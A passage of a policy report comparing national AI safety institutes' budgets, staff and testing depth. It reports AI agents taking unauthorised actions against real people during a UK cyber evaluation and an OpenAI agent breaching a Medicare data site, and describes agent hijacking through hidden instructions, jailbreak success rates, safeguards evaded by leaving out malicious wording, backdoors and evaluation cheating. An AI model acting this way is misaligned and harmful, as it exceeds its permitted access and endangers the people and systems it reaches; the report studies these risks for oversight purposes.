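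On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents with internet access had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs and finds no evidence that they caused harm. The institute stopped the related tests within about an hour of the alert.

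AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several teams worked on this with support from the NCSC. Most testing could resume in the week of 1 October, but some of the security work is unfinished.

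The pause lasted about nine weeks. The institute hasn't published how many people it diverted, but if 20 of them worked on nothing else throughout, that would be about three and a half person-years of work. At roughly £189,000 per employee, it would cost about £650,000, or 1% of the annual budget. The same diversion would have been harder for CAISI, where 20 people would be at least half the staff.

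The larger effect was a delay in results. The institute had published its Mythos findings six days after that model's announcement. GPT-6 Astra was already in its simulations by late September, but the institute published no cyber range results for that model until 1 December. The pause probably explains part of the delay, though building and running a harder range also takes time.

A small budget didn't cause the incident either. The institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring caught the problem, but nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself. An institute with more than 100 technical staff could have built it. The incident suggests that dangerous tests need security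 engineers as well as testers, and that more of these engineers are needed as models become more capable.

### What remains thin or absent

Cost is the clearest limit on how fully the institute can draw out a model's abilities. It acknowledges that it could use more computing in each test and that it doesn't always build a special set-up for each model. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes its warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Developers also often don't let the institute retrain their models, and retraining can remove refusals and reveal hidden skills. Its scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, apart from those that models inflate by cheating.

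The institute has also concentrated on general-purpose language models. Its published work did not cover specialised biological models, which design proteins or predict how they behave, until October 2026. It could have afforded to start earlier, so this looks like a choice of priorities. By contrast, its work does not cover bias because ministers excluded it.

The apparent lack of testing for nuclear and radiological weapons is harder to explain. The Trends Report includes neither among its domains, and none of the known testing contracts mentions them. The institute could afford a first set of automated questions, since DSIT paid Deloitte £400,000, or 0.6% of a year's budget, for a set in chemistry and biology. The institute's mission also seems to allow this testing, because it covers national security risks in general.

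Secrecy is the likelier reason. Much of the knowledge needed to write and mark nuclear questions is classified, and Britain's specialists work mainly at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that state testers are valuable because they can use national security information. Tests that use such information may well exist unpublished.

Priorities may matter too. A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to obtain, so a chatbot's advice would remove only one of several obstacles. That argument is much weaker for a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives and could use sources from hospitals or industry. The radiological gap is therefore the more worrying of the two, if it is real.

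## What has the US centre tested with a much smaller budget?

CAISI has published tests of hacking, agent security, safeguards and foreign propaganda, nearly all of them automated. Only its hacking work has reached the top of the test-depth scale, and it did so using a British cyber range. CAISI has published very little on whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons, and no tests since 2024 that are relevant to loss of human control. Since it became CAISI in June 2025, it has published six assessments of particular models, all of them Chinese.

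| Risk domain | Most demanding published work | Test depth |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | A joint test with UK AISI on a 32-step cyber range | 4 (2 without the British range) |
| Agent security | A private simulation in which attackers try to hijack an AI agent | 2 |
| Safeguards | Private sets of harmful cyber and biology requests | 2 |
| Foreign propaganda | A comparison of how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives | 2 |
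| Chemical and biological weapons | Public biology questions, in a joint test with the UK in 2024 | 1 |
| Loss of control | Public tests of AI-development skills, in the same 2024 test | 1 |
| Hidden backdoors in foreign models | None | 0 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | 0 |

### Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the job of evaluating advanced Chinese models and publishing the results. The centre released its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models through 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

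In the US centre's tests, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Announcing the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". CAISI's findings haven't always supported that claim. In 2025 it found that one American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost, but by May 2026 the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

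CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

The DeepSeek V4 evaluation is the best example of how the centre compares models. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The method finds the values that best fit all the results, so a model gets more credit for solving hard tasks than easy ones.

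CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated that China was about eight months behind.

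DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months behind the frontier. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more trustworthy, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and two of them were not public. However, hacking counts for only a fifth of the overall score, and the three mathematics benchmarks barely distinguish between the four models CAISI listed, which all scored at least 90% on each. The estimate measures general ability, so a model could be much closer to the frontier in one dangerous skill.

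The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall ability matched that of an American model from six months earlier, but its hacking ability matched that of one from only four months earlier.

### Cyberattack

CAISI relies on two cyber benchmarks. It built CTF-Archive from 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges on a teaching platform at Arizona State University. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The 16 milestones range from triggering a crash to running any code on the target, and the model's score is the share it reaches across all 41 flaws.

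| Model | CTF-Archive score | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 39.3% | 21.4% |

The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive is small enough to be due to chance, but Mythos was clearly better at building working attacks. An institute that ran only capture-the-flag challenges would have missed that advantage.

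CAISI's automated tests may understate what models can do. In the DeepSeek V4 evaluation, it limited each attempt at a CTF-Archive challenge to 1 million weighted tokens, far below the 10 million or more that some of UK AISI's tasks needed. CAISI also ran only part of CTF-Archive on DeepSeek V4 and used statistics to estimate the full score, 32%. It gave no reason for this, but the most likely one is to save time or computing.

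Even so, the two institutes reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. CAISI estimated a four-month lag from automated benchmarks alone, which falls between the AI Security Institute's lower and upper estimates from its own tasks and cyber ranges. The cheaper method seems to have been good enough for ranking models against one another, but it provides much less evidence about whether a model could break into a real company.

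CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a British cyber range, with a limit of 100 million tokens. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it never ran its own code on the target in 41 tries, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

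The institutes published these results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and before it had published the model's weights. The way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Small differences between reports mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report and 21.4% in CAISI's own report from the same month.

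CAISI published its latest assessment, of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In their own tests, simulated attackers using simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time.

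### Agent security and safeguards

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in the emails or documents that an AI agent reads for its user. In the 2025 evaluation, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in the simulation.

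CAISI's private test, HijackEval, puts the agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, testers hid 31 publicly known attacks in this material to try to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. They chose the best attack for each model on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, a precaution careful testers also take with elicitation.

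None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. CAISI ran this test on only one malicious task with five repeats, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would resist other attacks.

The safeguard tests are also small. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried them with and without public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. With 30 requests, the margin of error can reach 18 percentage points either way.

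CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real attacks but don't state a malicious purpose, and it never refused. Its safeguards apparently responded more to malicious wording than to dangerous work, so an attacker could get help by leaving out the motive. A test with only the 30 malicious requests would have made the model look much safer.

### Chemical and biological weapons

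In the same assessment, CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and how much detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in greater detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures willingness to help. A model that confidently gave wrong answers could score as badly as one that gave a working method.

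The science benchmarks don't fill this gap. The five models in the GLM-5.2 assessment scored between 90.4% and 95.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The test isn't about weapons, and it is too easy to distinguish the models.

The closest thing to a published test of biological ability is a 2024 pre-deployment test with the British institute, which NIST lists among the centre's work. The two institutions tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The American part of the biology testing used public questions, which is why the rating is 1.

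CAISI almost certainly does more work on chemical and biological risks than it publishes. It has a chemical and biological team and an outside contractor, and it has drafted a guide to human uplift studies. But its published work doesn't show how much any current model would help someone make a weapon. Its budget would also limit how many trials with people it could run, since the small Imperial College trial that UK AISI bought would take almost 3% of CAISI's annual appropriation.

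### Loss of control

CAISI has published no tests of whether models deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist being shut down. Its 2024 work on AI development measured a skill that a runaway model might use, but did not cover how the model behaved.

The centre's remit partly explains the gap, because NIST directs it towards "demonstrable risks". Loss of control was easier to dismiss as speculative in 2025, when the centre got that remit, than it is now. ABC News reports that in September 2026 the president asked AI companies for a voluntary safety pact after alarming accounts of AI systems escaping their makers' control.

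In autumn 2026 CAISI published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and testing of models. It has also written about agents that cheat in evaluations. Both help other testers, but neither includes test results for a particular model.

### Tests of American models

CAISI's assessments of Chinese models also include scores for American models, for comparison. They are now the best public evidence of its work with American developers.

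To measure the full hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, CAISI tested versions without the separate filters that block dangerous requests. The public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have these filters, and Mythos Preview has no public version, so the developers must have given CAISI special access. The models could still refuse requests because CAISI did not remove the caution they had learned in training, so their scores may be slightly too low.

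Developers have described other tests. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could combine them with agent hijacking to take over a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This attack on a real product was more demanding than HijackEval, and CAISI's rating for agent security would be higher if the centre had published the work itself.

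A developer's account is useful, but the company chooses which findings to describe, and it has more reason to describe a flaw it has already fixed than one it can't fix. The agreements are also voluntary, so a developer could stop providing access after a damaging report. The government has less leverage over the next test if the developer knows that CAISI cannot publish.

### What the centre borrows

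CAISI gets much of its capacity from other organisations. Its broadest partnership is Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), an interagency taskforce that it set up in November 2024 and chaired. The founding members included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to share expertise and equipment, and to test models together.

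The Energy Department's laboratories have large computers, as well as the weapons scientists and classified data that IFP counts on to keep CAISI's own staff small. By relying on the laboratories, CAISI loses some control over what the tests contain and what it can say about them. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so when a test uses classified information, another agency probably decides who sees the result.

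CAISI's lack of published nuclear work is a poor measure of what the US government has done, because other agencies can test AI models for nuclear risks without it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, has worked directly with Anthropic. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had built a filter that told dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

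The NSA's hackers know how governments attack networks, which helps in judging whether a model can do something new or just makes known attacks easier. Homeland Security knows about defending them, because its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) works with the operators of power grids, hospitals and banks. Both agencies have their own priorities and could build tests without CAISI.

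UK AISI supplies software as well as the cyber range, and CAISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, a free evaluation program that UK AISI wrote. Depending on the range is riskier. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations soon after the joint Kimi K3 report, and any further joint test on the range would probably have had to wait until the pause ended.

CAISI can use public benchmarks from universities and companies for the cost of running them. It put together five of the nine capability benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment, but three of those five consist of questions from school and university mathematics contests. Only PortBench, which measures how well a model can rewrite a program in another language, was private. Developers can train on public questions, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench even though Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly equal to newer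 Anthropic models.

Developers' own results can save work, and CAISI uses them mainly to check that it has set a model up correctly. It reruns a benchmark that the developer has reported, and a matching score suggests that the setup is right. It can't rely on developers' results to assess safety. Z.ai, for example, reported none on hacking, agent security or safeguards for GLM-5.2.

The centre also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study private data and models without exposing them. These methods could let CAISI examine a model without the developer handing it over.

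### The order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security that gave other agencies a central role in testing models for hacking ability. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, described its terms in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

The order directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to create "a classified benchmarking process" to measure the hacking ability of advanced models. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments.

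There are good reasons to involve these agencies. The NSA has far more experience of real cyberattacks than CAISI, and it can compare a model's abilities with those of secret hacking tools. The Treasury is an odd choice for a technical job, but banks are an obvious target for cyberattacks, and the department had already called their chief executives to a meeting after Mythos appeared. CISA, which had waited weeks for access to Mythos, was in a weaker position to help set the standard for judging such models.

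As Budd describes it, the order covers only hacking, where CAISI's published tests are deepest. It adds people and secret knowledge where the government was already strongest, and does nothing for testing on biology or loss of control. The US government also ends up with two sets of cyber tests. That could be useful if the NSA checked CAISI's results against its own, but a developer might reasonably ask why it has to give access to both.

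Budd asked the administration to let CAISI and the NSA work together. CAISI could test models quickly with methods that outsiders can check, while the NSA handled questions that require classified information. That division would suit both agencies if CAISI could still publish.

### The halt on publishing

A week after the order, on 9 June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI because of national security concerns. On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, the White House officials whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre. He cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings from tests of advanced models, and asked them to let it publish as much as possible.

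Budd argued that open findings help researchers and developers throughout the country. He cited CAISI's work on DeepSeek, in which the centre had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Budd, who belongs to the president's own party, praised the centre in his letter for doing what the AI Action Plan had asked of it.

The halt was only partial. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter (CAISI, 2026). Reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. CAISI thus published three assessments in the two months to mid-September, as many as in the eight months before the halt.

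Members of Congress were still asking about the halt in August. CAISI released the GLM-5.3 assessment in September and has since published the incident guidance and the draft guide to uplift studies, so the Associated Press's later description of a centre that no longer published its research was too broad. Most likely, the White House now decides what CAISI can release, and approves reports on Chinese models. It may also be that officials lifted the ban in July and the centre has had little to publish since. CAISI published no other model assessment in the nearly ten weeks between the GLM-5.3 assessment and the uplift guide, but it had gone five months without one before the halt.

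The practical loss from the halt is hard to measure. CAISI had published no separate assessment of an American model since the joint tests of 2024, so such publications may have lapsed before the halt. But the halt did remove the prospect of a public US assessment of models such as Mythos, like the one UK AISI had published.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for unreleased American models, because a detailed report could show attackers which weaknesses to target or show competitors how far ahead a company is. There is little reason to keep results secret for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Publishing only on Chinese models is consistent with this reasoning, but also with a government preference for publicising foreign companies' weaknesses, and readers have no way to tell which motive is behind it.

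### The list of tasks

CAISI has six teams and probably 30 to 40 people, including managers and support staff, or five to seven per team. IFP's minimal centre would have about 57 people.

A staff this size can assess a model quickly when the tests are automated and most already exist, as was the case for GLM-5.2. The centre completed that assessment 22 days after the model's release, covering nine capability benchmarks as well as agent security and safeguards. Two of the nine benchmarks measured a dangerous ability, which was hacking in both cases.

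CAISI also has other work that takes people away from testing models. It must follow the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, represent the United States in standards bodies, and help industry write voluntary standards. It has published guidance on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after their release. It has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate the AI models it offers them.

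Detecting backdoors is the clearest example of a task that CAISI has but hasn't visibly carried out. A backdoor is a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave, for instance by writing insecure code when it sees a certain phrase. IFP calls backdoor detection an open research problem that could absorb many more staff. CAISI's published work covers Chinese models in detail but doesn't mention a backdoor test, so the most likely obstacle is that nobody has a reliable method, and six or seven people are unlikely to invent one alongside their other work.

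CAISI's tests leave out persuasion for a different reason. Its remit includes foreign influence, so it measures whether Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, but it has no comparable duty to test whether American models can change people's political views.

Nobody has visibly taken on the job of checking whether companies comply with the September safety pact. The president asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration hasn't said how it will verify this. CAISI is the obvious candidate because it already has agreements with the main developers, but it would need to look at how companies train and monitor their models, which none of its published tests have done.

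## What can the other national institutes test?

Most government institutes outside Britain and the United States test how AI models behave in different languages and whether AI agents leak private information. None of the six compared below is known to have published a test of whether a model helps people make weapons. Canada and Australia give their institutes about $7 million and $5 million a year, not far below the $10 million for CAISI, the US centre. Money alone therefore can't explain why CAISI's published hacking tests go much further.

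### Money, staff and coverage

The table converts currencies at 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, 77 to the Singapore dollar and 65 to the Australian dollar. An unknown figure isn't necessarily secret, because a small institute's money may be part of its host's accounts. The last column gives each institute's deepest level of testing in any domain.

| Institute | Host body | Yearly budget | Staff | Domains | Test depth |
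|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | IPA, a public technology agency | Unknown | About 30, including part-timers | Languages; tools for companies to test their own systems | 1 |
| South Korea | ETRI, a public research institute | Unknown | Unknown | Data leaks by agents; deepfakes planned | 2 |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University and IMDA, a government agency | Less than S$10m ($7.7m) | Unknown | Languages, data leaks by agents, effects on people | 2 |
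| Canada | Federal government, with research at CIFAR | C$10m ($7.2m) | Unknown | How AI graders mark answers in different languages | 1 |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$7.5m ($4.8m) | Unknown | Languages, data leaks, fraud and cyberattack, in joint tests | 1 |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Unknown, but €9.1m for test contracts | Over 140, with over 40 on AI safety | Five risks, all under contract | 0 |

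Singapore and South Korea get a 2 because they ran their own test of whether agents leak data. The institutes with a 1 have worked with existing benchmarks or contributed to shared tests. These ratings are based on the institutes' short descriptions of their work, so they are less certain than the British and American ones. Every institute in the table would get a 0 for chemical and biological weapons.

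The comparison leaves out Kenya and France, which belong to the ten-member international network, and India and China, which have institutes outside it. Their omission doesn't mean that these countries test little.

The Canadian figure is an average, based on the initial budget of C$50 million over five years in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). (CAISI here always means the American centre, although the Canadian institute uses the same abbreviation.) Australia has set aside A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*.

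Singapore's figure of S$50 million is an upper limit. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* says that this grant, which started in October 2022, funds the Digital Trust Centre, the university centre that does the institute's technical work. The centre also trains researchers and helps companies develop products, so the institute gets only part of the money. Aw's *Singapore to invest in and grow digital trust capabilities* says the grant covers five years, so it will run out in autumn 2027 unless the government renews it.

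Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of South Korea's AI safety institute, said it would have "sharply increased funding" in 2026 to expand its testing (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Without the amount, the increase cannot be compared with those at other institutes.

Headcounts are harder to find than budgets. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists about 30 staff at the institute itself, about 60 at CAISI and about 200 at UK AISI. Official statements and budgets suggest lower totals of 30 to 40 for CAISI and 115 to 140 for UK AISI. The Japanese figures fit Transformer's finding that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, and they may include borrowed and part-time people. If CAISI has 60 staff, other agencies must be lending it many of them, since its appropriation would pay for about half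 that number.

But the Japanese comparison is wrong about at least one institute. It lists about 60 staff for the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The Commission told the European Parliament that the office has more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The safety unit alone is therefore larger than Japan's whole institute, and about the size of CAISI on the lower estimate.

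The EU office has struggled to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that neither the head of the safety unit nor the lead scientific adviser was in place. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Delescluse became head of the unit in December 2025, about a year and a half after the office opened, and that the adviser's post was still empty. In July 2026 the Commission was again looking for technology specialists to help supervise AI companies (European Commission, 2026).

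### Japan: borrowing from existing research bodies

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 as a small secretariat inside IPA, with 12 ministries and agencies taking part. Five research and technology bodies, including IPA and the national research institute RIKEN, have signed agreements to do joint studies with the institute and advise it. These partnerships give it access to far more expertise than a staff of 30 could provide, and it doesn't have to build laboratories.

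Much of its output helps companies test their own products. In 2024 the institute published one guide on what to evaluate in an AI system and another on how to attack it. Companies found these hard to turn into tests, so in September 2025 it released a free program with ready-made questions. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. More than 30 organisations take part in related working groups, including one on healthcare and one on robotics.

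The Japan AI Safety Institute calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members have different rules for handling information, and says its many layers of governance make quick decisions difficult. It also attributes its trouble hiring to civil service pay. UK AISI took six days to publish its findings on Mythos, and an institute that needs agreement from several bodies would probably have taken longer.

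Under a plan that Japan's cabinet approved in December 2025, the country's AI Safety Institute would immediately double its staff to about 60. The institute wants to build its own facilities for evaluating models, then use them to test whether people could misuse the most advanced models. In March 2026 it had six teams, none named for evaluation. By July it had three, including one for evaluation and research (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The reorganisation suggests that the plan is under way, but the institute has not yet shown that it can test for dangerous abilities.

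South Korea's institute also depends on a research body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. A consortium of 24 companies and institutions works with the institute, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Using an existing employer's payroll and offices saves a new institute time but ties it to that employer's pay scales.

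### Canada: paying universities

Canada's institute spends much of its budget on outside research. Its research programme at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, has C$27 million (Lowey 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). That money is probably part of the institute's C$50 million, which would leave C$23 million over five years, or about US$3.3 million a year, for everything else.

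*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) reports that ten projects received C$100,000 each for one year, enough to support up to two postdoctoral researchers per project. Canada's ten grants cost about as much as two and a half small laboratory trials of the kind UK AISI bought, and they train people who may later work on evaluations.

Grants are a poor way to test a new model quickly. A professor chooses a question and takes months to publish an answer, while a government may want to know within days whether a new model can hack a power company. The programme has also chosen to start with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That makes loss of control a low priority in the grants, although Canada separately joined UK AISI in funding research on keeping AI systems aligned with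 human values (Government of Canada, 2025).

University research can still improve everyone's tests. CIFAR (2026) describes a project by Bei Jiang on "long-tail failures", which are rare cases in which a model breaks its rules. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). A service with millions of users would produce hundreds of dangerous answers at that rate. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. Jiang wants to apply statistical methods for rare events, which testers of language models seldom use. A method that needs fewer conversations would save money for the British and American institutes as well as the Canadian one.

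### Singapore: languages and agents

Singapore's institute has concentrated on testing whether models are reliable and safe in different languages and cultures, a subject that larger institutes neglect. This includes testing whether safeguards still work when the user isn't writing in English. Developers train models largely on English text, so a model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language.

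The Singapore institute, working with Japan, translated local safety benchmarks into several languages. Translating a benchmark costs much less than creating one, but someone has to check that each question keeps its meaning and that the harm it describes makes sense in the other culture. A small country with several official languages, such as Singapore, can easily find people to do these checks.

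The Singapore AI Safety Institute worked with Canada to study whether AI graders score answers consistently across languages. For example, a model might give harmful answers 20% of the time in both English and Malay. If the grader recognises 90% of them in English but only 70% in Malay, the model will appear to fail 18% of the time in English and 14% in Malay, and a tester would wrongly conclude that it was safer in Malay.

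Language tests matter to more than local users, because anyone can use a translation program to send a request in a language where a safeguard fails. UK AISI's safeguard tests depend on a few skilled attackers finding new methods, and a broad test in many languages could catch simpler failures that they miss.

The institute's second speciality is agents. It worked with South Korea to test whether agents leak private data during routine tasks. It also studies emotional dependence on AI and "cognitive offloading", in which people let AI do their thinking for them. Most of these tests are fairly cheap and need no security clearance. They provide little information about whether a model could help someone make a virus or break into a company's network.

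Japan's healthcare and robotics groups apply a similar idea to single industries. An institute that knows how hospitals use AI can test for mistakes that a general benchmark would not cover. But the groups take their examples mostly from companies, so they may miss risks that the companies don't notice or don't want to discuss.

### The EU: buying tests one risk at a time

The European Commission has gone furthest in outsourcing its tests. Five of the six lots in its €9.08 million tender each cover one risk, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Four of these cover weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and total €6.8 million. The fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI. That leaves about €2.3 million for the fifth and sixth lots together.

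Each of the five risk contractors first holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how an AI model could lead to the harm it covers, describe specific scenarios and set thresholds. It then builds tests for those scenarios. Thresholds make test results easier to use because officials have decided beforehand what score would worry them. If they set the threshold after seeing the scores, the company could argue that it was arbitrary.

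*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the consortium that will provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models. FAR.AI's partners include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio (SecureBio, 2026). The contract covers radiological and nuclear threats, for which neither UK AISI nor CAISI has published a test.

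SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI to develop biological evaluations, which is further evidence that CAISI does more work on biology than it publishes. The EU and the United States will therefore rely partly on the same specialists. This could save both of them time, since few organisations know how to write such tests. But if SecureBio misjudges which laboratory steps are hard, both governments' results could contain the same mistake, and the matching results would seem to confirm each other.

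The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender specifies that the new tests remain private. Secrecy matters more for a regulator than for a voluntary tester, because a company facing a fine has a stronger reason to train its model on the questions. But other institutes can't use or check the tests unless the Commission agrees to share them.

A contract lets an office start work quickly in a field where it has no specialists. The office still needs technical staff to judge whether the contractor's tests are any good and to explain the results to the officials who enforce the law. Tests also become too easy for new models, as the old British cyber ranges did, and €2 million for cyberattack testing would not last long if the Commission had to replace the tests every year. With more than 40 people in its safety unit, the Commission can probably supervise five contractors. Its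 rating is 0 in every domain because it had no known published results from them by early December 2026, though it has paid for work in more domains than any other institute in the table.

### Australia: a new institute with a growing job

Australia's institute is the newest of the six. The government announced it in November 2025 and opened it in 2026. It belongs to the industry department and combines the other countries' methods. CSIRO, the national science agency, leads a joint project on how people can supervise very capable AI systems, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security and electronic intelligence, is a technical partner. The institute's first publication, in August, was a study of the risks when AI agents from different organisations interact. The department commissioned the study from the Gradient Institute, according to GovTech Review's *Government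 report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in *AI Safety Forum* that the institute had begun testing advanced models with technical partners in its first month. It has agreements with some developers and with the British and Canadian institutes, and its team includes former staff of UK AISI and Google DeepMind. The institute has published no results from those tests, so the claim is hard to judge. Partners may have done most of the testing, which would be sensible for an institute a few months old.

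In November 2026 the Australian government gave its AI Safety Institute a much harder job. In June, an OpenAI agent had got into a government website holding data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In response, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a regulator with power to impose large fines, and said companies would have to let outsiders test their models. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the institute would do the independent testing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. The institute is not a regulator, but its findings could now lead to a penalty.

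*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) quotes the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society wants the government to set minimum skills for anyone who tests high-risk models. At IFP's figure of $350,000 for an American technical employee, A$7.5 million would pay for at most 14 people and leave nothing for contracts or computing. Australian salaries may be lower, but even 20 people would have trouble testing every important model thoroughly enough to support a fine.

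The government fixed that budget almost a year before it announced the new duties, so it may add money. Even before the breach, Kate Chaney, a member of the Australian parliament, argued in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026) that the funding was far too low for the task. She wrote that UK AISI receives 16 times as much. At two Australian dollars to the pound, UK AISI's annual budget is nearly 18 times as large.

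### The network's joint tests

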